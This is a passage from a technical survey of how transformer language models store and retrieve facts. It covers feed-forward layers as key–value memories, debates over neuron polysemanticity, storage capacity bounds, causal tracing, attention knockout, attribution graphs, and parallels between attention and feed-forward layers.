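The same blending happens between layers. For about a third of the prefixes, the model's final prediction already ranked first in the residual stream within the bottom few layers. Feed-forward layers usually left the top token unchanged. When a layer did change it, the new top token was usually a third token rather than the one the layer itself ranked first, as if the layer had suppressed the leading candidate and another had overtaken it. Geva and colleagues inspected 100 such changes in the last layer. In 66, the new word had little to do with the old one ("people" became "same"), and in the other 34 the two were related ("later" became "earlier").

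Asking a value to predict one exact word may be too strict. In a 2022 follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues looked at the whole group of tokens that a value promotes. If $e_w$ is the output matrix's vector for a token $w$, slot $i$ changes that token's score by

$$m_i\,(v_i\cdot e_w)$$

so one value can raise the scores of many related tokens together. They found that these groups often form a concept that people can recognise. By increasing the coefficients of a few hand-picked values in GPT-2, they also reduced the toxicity of its text by almost half. This intervention is stronger evidence than the projections, because it shows that changing the values changes the model's output in the expected direction. But a concept is not yet a fact. A slot that promotes Italian cities would help with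 "Rome" in many different sentences, and other slots or layers would have to rule out Milan.

### Is one neuron one memory?

The key–value reading treats each hidden neuron as a separate memory. Many researchers came to doubt this because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). The usual explanation is superposition, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. The post adds that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance if the features are exactly perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. In either case, a single memory would be a pattern across many neurons, and a list of what activates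 each neuron would be misleading.

Researchers therefore began to train sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's output, expands it into a large set of new units, and reconstructs the output from the few that are active. It has the same form as a feed-forward layer, with one matrix of keys and one of values, but its training penalises having many units active at once. A transcoder is similar, but predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether this extra training produces clearer units than the slots already in the model. In one test, a language model describes what activates a unit and then uses the description to predict when the unit will be active in new text. In another, one of the researchers inspected 50 units of each type without knowing which was which. These are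 the results for a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B:

| Units | Description score (1 is perfect) | Clear pattern, out of 50 | No clear pattern, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward slots | 0.71 | 14 | 36 |
| Feed-forward slots, ten most active only | 0.77 | 18 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 15 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 27 | 23 |
| Feed-forward slots with random weights | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

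The slots do nearly as well as the sparse autoencoder, but neither does well. The researcher could not interpret about 70% of the slots or of the autoencoder's features, and the description scores are not far above those for random weights. Geva and colleagues' students, by contrast, found a pattern for every key, probably partly because the bar was lower: a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes.

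In the same comparison, 41% of the slots had no close counterpart among the transcoder's units, and 66% of the transcoder's units had none among the slots. The transcoder may have split mixed slots into simpler parts or created units that the model doesn't use.

Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were then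 easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The sign matters because neurons in gated feed-forward layers can have negative activations, so a neuron can either add its value or subtract it, and may do so for different reasons. Cammarata says the estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one job that branched out, but a stricter judge might count two.

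In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero at each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. A language model given a written description of a neuron could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still regard some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

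Even if most slots are easy to describe, a prediction still draws on many of them, as it did in the model that Geva and colleagues studied. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% limit to measure how many neurons had to be kept in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

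*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. A neuron that responds to several unrelated inputs may still add only one concept each time. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron is involved in both facts because they share an answer, so it does not store either fact by itself. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. They also found that individual neurons' output vectors can steer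 a model about as well as trained methods can.

Researchers still disagree about how clean neurons are, partly because they count different things. They agree that a model spreads its predictions and facts over many neurons, which matters more for the memory view. A slot can therefore have an intelligible key and value without being a complete memory.

### How many facts fit in a layer

Calculations of how many facts a layer can hold also count against one slot per fact. Suppose a layer must be able to store any pairing of $F$ subjects with $F$ possible answers, such as countries with capitals. There are $F^F$ such pairings, and telling them apart takes

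$$\log_2 F^F = F\log_2 F \ \text{ bits}$$

If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as $F \log F$. Giving every fact its own slot takes $2dF$ parameters, since a slot has $d$ input weights and $d$ output weights. For a million facts and $d = 1{,}024$, this comes to about 2 billion, whereas $F\log_2 F$ is about 20 million. (The true minimum differs from 20 million by a constant factor, which depends on the number of bits per parameter.)

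Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show how to build a layer by hand that grows at the efficient rate. Let $s_i$ be the vector for a subject, such as France, and $o_i$ the vector for its answer. Their gated layer first multiplies its input by two random matrices $A$ and $G$, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry:

$$\phi(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx)$$

This gives every subject its own pattern of activation across all the hidden units. The output matrix is a sum with one term per fact, $B = \sum_i o_i\,\phi(s_i)^\top$. For an input $z$, the layer therefore returns

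$$B\,\phi(z) = \sum_i o_i\,\big(\phi(s_i)\cdot\phi(z)\big)$$

The number in brackets is roughly proportional to $(s_i\cdot z)^2$. If $z$ is the vector for France, the term for Paris is large and the other terms are small. The small terms still add up, and with too many facts this interference can put a wrong answer ahead. Garcia and colleagues measure safety by the margin, the score of the right answer minus that of its closest rival. For vectors spread evenly in all directions and a layer with $d_m$ hidden units, they prove that the smallest margin is at least

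$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{d_m\, d}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is positive once $d_m d$ exceeds $C^2 F\log F$. The layer has $3 d_m d$ parameters, so it can store $F$ facts with a number of parameters in the order of $F \log F$. Vectors in real language models cluster together, which raises the cost.

In this construction the layer as a whole works as a key–value memory, but every hidden unit contributes to every fact, so no single unit stores a fact by itself. Trained networks may do something similar. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues cite studies in which language models stored facts at the $F \log F$ rate, which would be hard to explain if each fact had its own hidden unit. But those studies measured whole models, so they can't show how much the feed-forward layers stored. The best hand-built layer by Garcia and colleagues needed about six to ten times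 as many parameters as a trained layer to store the same number of facts.

A layer can store facts that the rest of the network can't reliably retrieve. Garcia and colleagues placed fact-storing layers in a one-layer Transformer and gave it prompts in which the subject stood among irrelevant tokens. Attention had to bring the subject's vector to the final position, but it also brought some content from the irrelevant tokens. A layer whose margin was barely positive answered correctly when it received the exact vector, but often failed inside the Transformer.

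With a large enough margin, researchers can replace the feed-forward layer without retraining the rest of the model. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer to name who wrote each book, with the facts stored in a feed-forward layer whose weights stayed fixed. They then changed 10% of the facts, trained a new feed-forward layer on the revised list, and swapped it in. The model recalled the new facts immediately. The swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines getting the changed facts right, leaving the others alone and coping with rephrased questions, and it hardly changed the model's predictions of other words. AlphaEdit, the best method they tried for adjusting existing weights, scored 0.550. When they used a hand-built layer for the swap, the score stayed above 0.98.

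The swap shows that a feed-forward layer can serve as a replaceable store of facts, but the researchers designed the model to make it do so. In related models, Dugan and colleagues removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the feed-forward layer. They also fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices, because attention might otherwise have learned the facts itself.

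### A model whose feed-forward layers can only look things up

In an ordinary model, it is difficult to say what a feed-forward layer is looking up, because its input already mixes the current token with information from the context. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed this difficulty by changing the architecture. Their feed-forward layers never read the residual stream. Each receives only the original embedding of the current token, $h^{(0)}$, so layer $\ell$ computes

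$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{Attention}(h^{(\ell)}) + \text{FeedForward}(h^{(0)})$$

A given token then produces the same feed-forward output in every sentence. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, one can calculate all the outputs in advance and look them up in a table. Jaiswal and colleagues found that similar tokens, such as personal names or places, activated similar sets of keys in the first layer of a model with a billion parameters.

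Jaiswal and colleagues then scaled down the feed-forward outputs of a trained model to see which tasks this affected most. Halving the outputs lowered the score by 70% on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The score fell by only 4% on Winogrande and 1% on BoolQ. They conclude that feed-forward memory matters more for recall than for reasoning.

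The comparison is weaker than it looks. Winogrande offers two choices, so the model's starting score of 52% was already close to chance. Its 62% on BoolQ is about what always answering "yes" would score. LAMBADA is a doubtful test of recall, because the missing word often appears earlier in the passage. The contrast between ARC-Easy and PIQA is more informative. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning and also offers two choices, the model's score fell only from 70% to 68%.

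Cutting the feed-forward layers off from context made prediction worse. Jaiswal and colleagues' 737-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. They closed most of the gap with a hybrid, Flex-MemoryLLM, which gives about three eighths of the feed-forward parameters to a linear layer that reads the residual stream. In models with a billion parameters, the hybrid came close to the ordinary design. Roughly five eighths of the feed-forward parameters could therefore be a fixed table of tokens with little effect on perplexity, while the rest had to use what attention had gathered from the context.

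## The combined account of factual recall: feed-forward layers retrieve, attention delivers

A model predicts the word after "The Space Needle is in downtown" from the vector at "downtown", three positions after the landmark's name ends. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. At "Needle", it could look up facts about the landmark, but attention would have to carry them to "downtown" to affect the prediction. At "downtown", it could look up the city, but only after attention had brought the landmark's name there. Recall therefore needs both kinds of layer, but either could act first.

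In the combined account, models recall facts mostly by using feed-forward layers to retrieve them and attention to deliver them. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the canonical picture. Information about the subject (the Space Needle) builds up at the last token of its name, information about the relation ("is in downtown") moves to later positions, and attention then fetches the answer from the feed-forward layers' output.

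### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where the model retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that blurs the subject instead of swapping it for another one. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and gives the correct word $o$ ("Seattle") the probability $P[o]$. The researcher saves every internal vector.
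2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space" and "Needle". The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of the embeddings, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to $P_*[o]$.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved vector, $h_i^{(\ell)}$, at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. All later computation continues from there.

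The total effect is what the noise costs, and the indirect effect is how much of that cost one restored vector recovers:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{(\ell)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, already completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right word from about 27% to 8.5%, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored either one residual-stream vector or the outputs of ten neighbouring layers of one kind:

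| What they restored | Position | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 points |
| Ten feed-forward outputs, around layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs, best window | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs, around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | about 8 points |

Feed-forward layers have about four times the effect of attention layers at "Needle", while attention matters more at "downtown". These effects are not shares of a total, because the same information can pass through several of these places on its way to the answer. Restoring the final vector at the end of the prompt must bring the whole prediction back, so some importance there is unavoidable. Surprisingly, restoring a vector in the middle of the network, at a word well before the end, could recover nearly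 half of what was lost.

To check whether "Needle" stands out only because it is the last token with noise on it, Meng and colleagues added noise to the token after the subject as well. The effects shrank somewhat but still peaked at the subject's last token.

The table's results come from restoring ten layers at a time. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single feed-forward or attention layer generally had almost no effect, and they concluded that the decisive information accumulates over many layers. For individual prompts, restoring the best window of feed-forward layers usually brought the probability nearly all the way back, to 23.6% on average. That average is biased upward because the best window was picked for each prompt after the results were known.

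Restoring a clean vector at "Needle" also changes what every later layer at that position computes, so the basic experiment can't separate the vector's effect from theirs. To separate them, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector while holding the feed-forward outputs at "Needle" at the values recorded in the corrupted run. Clean vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. This fits a process in which the early vector identifies the landmark, the feed-forward layers add facts about it, and the later vector already contains those facts. The corrupted outputs might push the model towards wrong answers, which would exaggerate the loss. But corrupted attention outputs could do the same, and holding those fixed produced no such difference between low and high layers.

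From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers take in a vector that encodes the subject and add remembered properties to it, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, and tested this by rewriting the weights of a single layer.

### Where the tracing results differ

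Sometimes the decisive token comes before the end of the name. For "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" triggers the lookup of the manufacturer, and the lookup of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters depends on "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". Meng and colleagues also describe a prompt in which the model's prediction that someone plays the piano seems to come from the word "performing", with no decisive lookup in the person's name. An average over 1,000 prompts hides such cases, some of which may not involve recall of a stored fact.

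Meng and colleagues found that the first attention layers had a larger effect at the last subject token in two other models, GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers). They suggested that attention weights might store more of the facts in these models, or that a network with fewer layers might have to process the subject's name in just one or two layers.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar early peak in the feed-forward layers. In models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, the early attention layers had the larger effect, with much of it concentrated in a single layer. (The DeepSeek model that they present alongside these is a Qwen model retrained on DeepSeek's outputs, so it isn't an independent case.)

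In the severing test, however, the effect hardly dropped when Choe and colleagues severed those attention layers in the Qwen-based models. They concluded that severing doesn't suppress attention enough, so they instead zeroed the output of either the attention or the feed-forward layers at the last subject token, five layers at a time. They then counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked words were related to the subject. By this count, attention mattered more than the feed-forward layers in the Qwen-based models. The count only measures whether the model still has the right topic, so it doesn't show whether the model gives the right answer.

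A large early effect of attention doesn't have to mean that attention stores the fact. Before any layer at "Needle" can look up the landmark, some attention head has to bring in "Space", or the model might as well be reading about sewing. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation, in a model that fills in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. With windows of ten layers, feed-forward layers dominated the tracing. With single layers, only the very first attention layer stood out, with an indirect effect of about 0.23, compared with 0.03 or less for any one feed-forward layer. The next experiment combined them:

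| What was restored in the early layers | Recovery |
|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.238 |
| First feed-forward layer | −0.015 |
| The eight feed-forward layers after the first | 0.781 |
| First attention layer and those eight feed-forward layers | 0.943 |

The combined result suggests that one attention layer prepares the subject's vector and the feed-forward layers then do most of the retrieval, with the work spread across so many of them that no single layer has a noticeable effect. The single-layer comparison alone would have suggested that attention does the recall. The Qwen results might have the same explanation, but Choe and colleagues did not run this kind of combined test.

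### How the answer reaches the last token

Causal tracing corrupts only the subject, so it provides little evidence about how the model uses the relation. The computation at "Needle" has no access to the later words "is in downtown", and the prompt might have continued "was built in" instead. Any lookup at "Needle" therefore has to retrieve properties of the subject without information about which one the sentence will require.

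In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each model. In their account, early feed-forward layers add many attributes to the subject's vector, information about the relation reaches the last position, and attention there extracts the attribute that matches the relation.

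To study the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the last subject token onto the vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, for example, the tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The attributes rate is the share of the top 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%. To find which layers add these attributes, they set the outputs of ten consecutive layers of one kind to zero at the last subject token. Removing early feed-forward layers cut the attributes rate by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

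The attributes rate is a loose measure, because the Wikipedia paragraphs supply over 1,000 acceptable tokens per subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment therefore seems to add a range of related words, only some of which reflect facts about the subject.

To trace the other two steps, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ before the softmax, they set it to minus infinity in every head of a layer:

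$$s_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} = 0$$

Position $i$ then receives nothing directly from position $j$ in that layer, and all of its attention weight goes to the remaining positions. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to chosen words, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J, and measured the relative drop in the answer's probability.

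Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the drop occurring at earlier layers. The last position seems to take in the relation first and the subject later, whether or not the subject came first in the sentence. GPT-2 XL usually kept its prediction when it could attend only to the last token of the subject's name, but the probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when it could attend only to an earlier token of the name.

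Part of the 60% is unrelated to the subject. Both models depend heavily on the first position in the prompt, whatever word is there, and many prompts begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position readable, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%. The two peaks remained, but in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to under 5%.

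Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that information can leak past a blocked connection. It may have crossed in an earlier layer, or it may take a detour through a third position. Blocking a wider window of layers reduces the first kind of leakage but disturbs more of the network. A large drop is therefore good evidence that a connection matters, but a small drop doesn't rule out that information passed between the two positions.

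Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention and feed-forward layer at the last position onto the vocabulary, and counted an extraction whenever the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of the prompts, and at least one feed-forward layer did for 31.3%. The attention figure dropped to 30.2% when the last position was blocked from attending to the subject. It also fell by up to half when attention received the subject's vector from an early layer, before enrichment. Attention layers thus produce the answer at the last position more often than feed-forward layers do, but they rely on earlier feed-forward layers to enrich the subject's vector.

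Attention also selects the answer from the information in the subject's vector. In the extractions, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector but first in the attention layer's output. Meng and colleagues' phrase "copying the accumulated sum" leaves out this selection. Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, the relation can guide the selection within one layer only by changing how strongly each head attends to "Needle". For example, a head that passes on places could attend to "Needle" more after "is in downtown" than after "was built in". Some heads may also supply the association from their own weights.

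### Attribution graphs

A newer method follows many small steps of a computation at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units, called features, reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Few features are active at a time, so a researcher can label them and draw a graph of how they affect each other and the output. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

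$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ sums all the direct routes from one feature to the other, through the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads.

Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" at 65% probability. Their attribution graph has two main paths to this answer. Features for "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Features for Michael Jordan activate features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features greatly changed the score of "basketball" but affected the other group of features much less, so the two paths run largely in parallel.

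In this account, the relation promotes a category, the subject promotes its own associations, and the right answer scores highest because both promote it. This differs slightly from the account in which the relation queries the subject, but a model could use both methods. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* also cites work in which several such mechanisms add up. Because of how Ameisen and colleagues built the graph, it can't rule out querying.

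Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, led it to answer "Sacramento".

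The swap is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because it produced the specific new answer that this explanation predicts. It is weaker evidence about how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

The graphs are also weak evidence for the division of labour itself, because the method assumes much of it. The transcoder replaces only the feed-forward layers, so every labelled feature represents feed-forward computation, and attention appears only in the arrows. If a head's own weights turned "Michael Jordan" into "basketball", the graph would show an arrow, just as it would if the head had only passed information along. Ameisen and colleagues note that there are direct arrows from the Jordan features to the score for "basketball"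 that pass through attention heads and no further feed-forward layer. The arrows alone don't show how much of the association the heads supplied.

The method also holds the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, both when drawing the graph and in the suppression experiments. The arrows therefore show what moved between positions but not why a head attended to a particular position. If "sport" influences the answer by directing heads towards "Jordan", the method misses that influence. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which this ruins the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked in which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers B. The graph traces this answer to features on the tokens after "(B)" but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

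### Carrying a value that the prompt doesn't state

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested the delivery step by swapping the outputs of both kinds of layer, so the result could have favoured either. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt contained a table pairing four languages with symbols, followed by a passage in one of those languages, such as Japanese. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. The passage never named the language, so the model had to identify it before using the table.

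Mazaheri took activations at the question from a prompt whose passage was in a different language, put them into the original run, and checked a few layers later how highly the other language ranked. Ordinary vocabulary projection is unreliable in the middle of a network, so Mazaheri used a correction from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic. This correction, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix $J_\ell$:

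$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer at the same position and all later ones. Ordinary projection is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

Swaps at the question had little effect before the middle of the network. The effect peaked around layer 39, where it was at least 17 times as large as anywhere below that region. Swapping only the attention output of layer 39 had 85% of the effect of swapping the whole residual-stream vector. None of the feed-forward outputs that Mazaheri tested in that region helped carry the language, and the one in layer 39 worked against it. When the question was whether the passage contained a question mark, attention in layer 39 carried only about a sixteenth as much information about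 the language. The amount of information that attention delivers therefore depends on what the question requires, even when the passage is the same. These figures use a logarithmic measure of rank. The peak disappears on a percentile scale, which Mazaheri says is because that scale barely distinguishes between the top few ranks.

Although the attention output delivered the language, swapping that output made the model choose the other language's symbol in only 1 of 80 cases, while swapping the residual-stream vector did so in 29. Even replacing every attention and feed-forward output from layers 36 to 42 at once had little effect on the choice, perhaps because the replaced outputs were incompatible with each other. Mazaheri also swapped parts of the passage to find where the route started, but none of them carried the language to the question, so it remains unclear where the model had worked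 out the language.

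## The overlap view: either kind of layer can store and either can select

The overlap view holds that attention and feed-forward layers do nearly the same calculation and that both can store learned associations, so it may not be possible to say clearly which of them supplied a fact. The evidence for this view comes mostly from algebra and small models, so it tells us more about what the layers can do than about what they do in large language models.

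### Two versions of one formula

Without scaling and biases, an attention head and a feed-forward layer with $m$ hidden units add the following at position $i$:

$$\text{Attention:}\quad \sum_{j\le i} \text{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j)\, v_j \qquad\qquad \text{Feed-forward:}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{m} f(h_i\cdot k_n)\, v_n$$

Both compare a vector with a set of keys and add up values according to how well the keys match. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Locas*, describe a feed-forward layer as unnormalised attention over a fixed set of key–value pairs. The differences are these:

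| | Attention head | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of keys and values | The prompt, through learned matrices | The weights themselves |
| Number of key–value pairs | Grows with the prompt | Fixed at $m$ |
| Normalisation | Weights sum to one, so a strong match takes weight from the others | Each weight is independent of the others |
| Reach | Current and earlier positions | Current position only |

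An attention head can even reproduce a hidden unit exactly. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove this for units that use the SiLU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU. Let $z = h_i\cdot k$ be the match between the current vector and the unit's key. Suppose a head can attend only to its own position, with a score of 0, or to an added "bias" token, with a score of $-z$. The weight on its own position is then

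$$\frac{e^0}{e^0+e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = \sigma(z)$$

If the head writes $z\,v$ from its own position and nothing from the bias token, its output is $z\,\sigma(z)\,v = \text{SiLU}(z)\,v$, which is the output of the hidden unit. A head can also closely approximate hidden units that use ReLU or GELU, another common activation function.

The construction is too impractical to serve as a hypothesis about real models. GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, and converting its feed-forward layers would add another 49,152 to each. Every new head would also have to put no attention on the rest of the prompt. Huben and Morris show that the QK weights could enforce this, but they calculate that in GPT-2 it would require a term of over a billion, which would interfere with training. A feed-forward layer also can't replicate attention in return, because it can't read other positions.

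### Memory slots inside attention

A more practical way to merge the two is to give each attention head some keys and values that don't come from the prompt. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, removed the feed-forward layers from a Transformer and added $N$ learned key–value pairs to every head, which they call persistent vectors. One softmax covers these pairs and the prompt together. If $\lambda_i$ is the total weight on the persistent vectors, the head's output is

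$$\text{output}_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\big[\text{weighted average of prompt values}\big] + \lambda_i\,\big[\text{weighted average of learned values}\big]$$

The average of the learned values depends only on the vector at position $i$, so it amounts to a small feed-forward layer with a softmax in place of ReLU. But $\lambda_i$ also depends on the prompt. A strong match in the prompt leaves less weight for the learned values, so the head sets the balance between context and memory in a single step.

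*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) finds the same kind of mixture in prefix tuning, which adapts a trained model by training only extra keys and values for its attention layers. The number of added vectors limits the change in the same way as the width of an adapter, a small network inserted into a model for the same purpose.

With as many persistent vectors as a feed-forward layer has hidden units, the number of parameters stays the same. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared their all-attention models with ordinary Transformers on three text collections. Lower scores are better:

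| Test | Measure | Transformer (parameters) | All-attention model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small models | Bits per character | 1.02 (39 million) | 1.01 (39 million) |
| enwik8, large models | Bits per character | 0.98 (209 million) | 0.98 (114 million) |
| text8, small models | Bits per character | 1.11 (38 million) | 1.11 (38 million) |
| text8, large models | Bits per character | 1.07 (209 million) | 1.08 (114 million) |
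| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 24.0 (151 million) | 20.6 (133 million) |

The small models are the fairest comparison because they match in size and both learn how far back each head should attend. The Transformer in the WikiText-103 row doesn't learn this, so the persistent vectors may not be the reason it scores worse.

When Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the persistent vectors as well as the feed-forward layers, the large model performed poorly on text8, although it still had 38 million parameters in its attention matrices. The model evidently needed slots like those in a feed-forward layer, but they didn't have to be in a separate layer. This counts against tying memory to one kind of layer, but it is not evidence that ordinary attention, where all keys and values come from the prompt, can work without such slots.

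Two other variants separated the prompt from the persistent vectors. Giving each its own softmax worked worse than using a joint one. Reserving half the heads for each also worked badly, which might suggest that a strict division of labour is harmful. However, that model left half its persistent vectors unused and so had fewer parameters.

### Facts as sums of outer products

Ordinary attention layers have no persistent vectors, so any facts they store must be in their matrices. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, explain how a single matrix can hold many associations. Let $u$ stand for the vector of a landmark and $v$ for the vector of its city. A matrix that stores two facts is

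$$W = v_{\text{Rome}}\,u_{\text{Colosseum}}^\top + v_{\text{Paris}}\,u_{\text{Louvre}}^\top$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix made by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. To look up the Colosseum, the model multiplies $W$ by its vector:

$$W u_{\text{Colosseum}} = v_{\text{Rome}}\,(u_{\text{Colosseum}}\cdot u_{\text{Colosseum}}) + v_{\text{Paris}}\,(u_{\text{Louvre}}\cdot u_{\text{Colosseum}})$$

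Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the two landmarks have a dot product of 0.1, and the two cities are perpendicular. The result is $v_{\text{Rome}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{Paris}}$, which gives "Rome" a score of 1 and "Paris" 0.1. Random vectors of $d$ numbers typically have dot products of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or under 0.02 for $d = 4{,}096$, so a large matrix can hold many facts before the interference matters.

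This calculation is the same whichever layer $W$ belongs to. Bietti and colleagues write a whole two-layer model in this form, including the induction circuit. The previous-token head stores a link from each position to the one before it, and the induction head's output matrix stores a link from each token to itself. Copying "Dursley" is then also a lookup in a memory that pairs "Dursley" with itself. The feed-forward matrix stores which tokens usually follow which.

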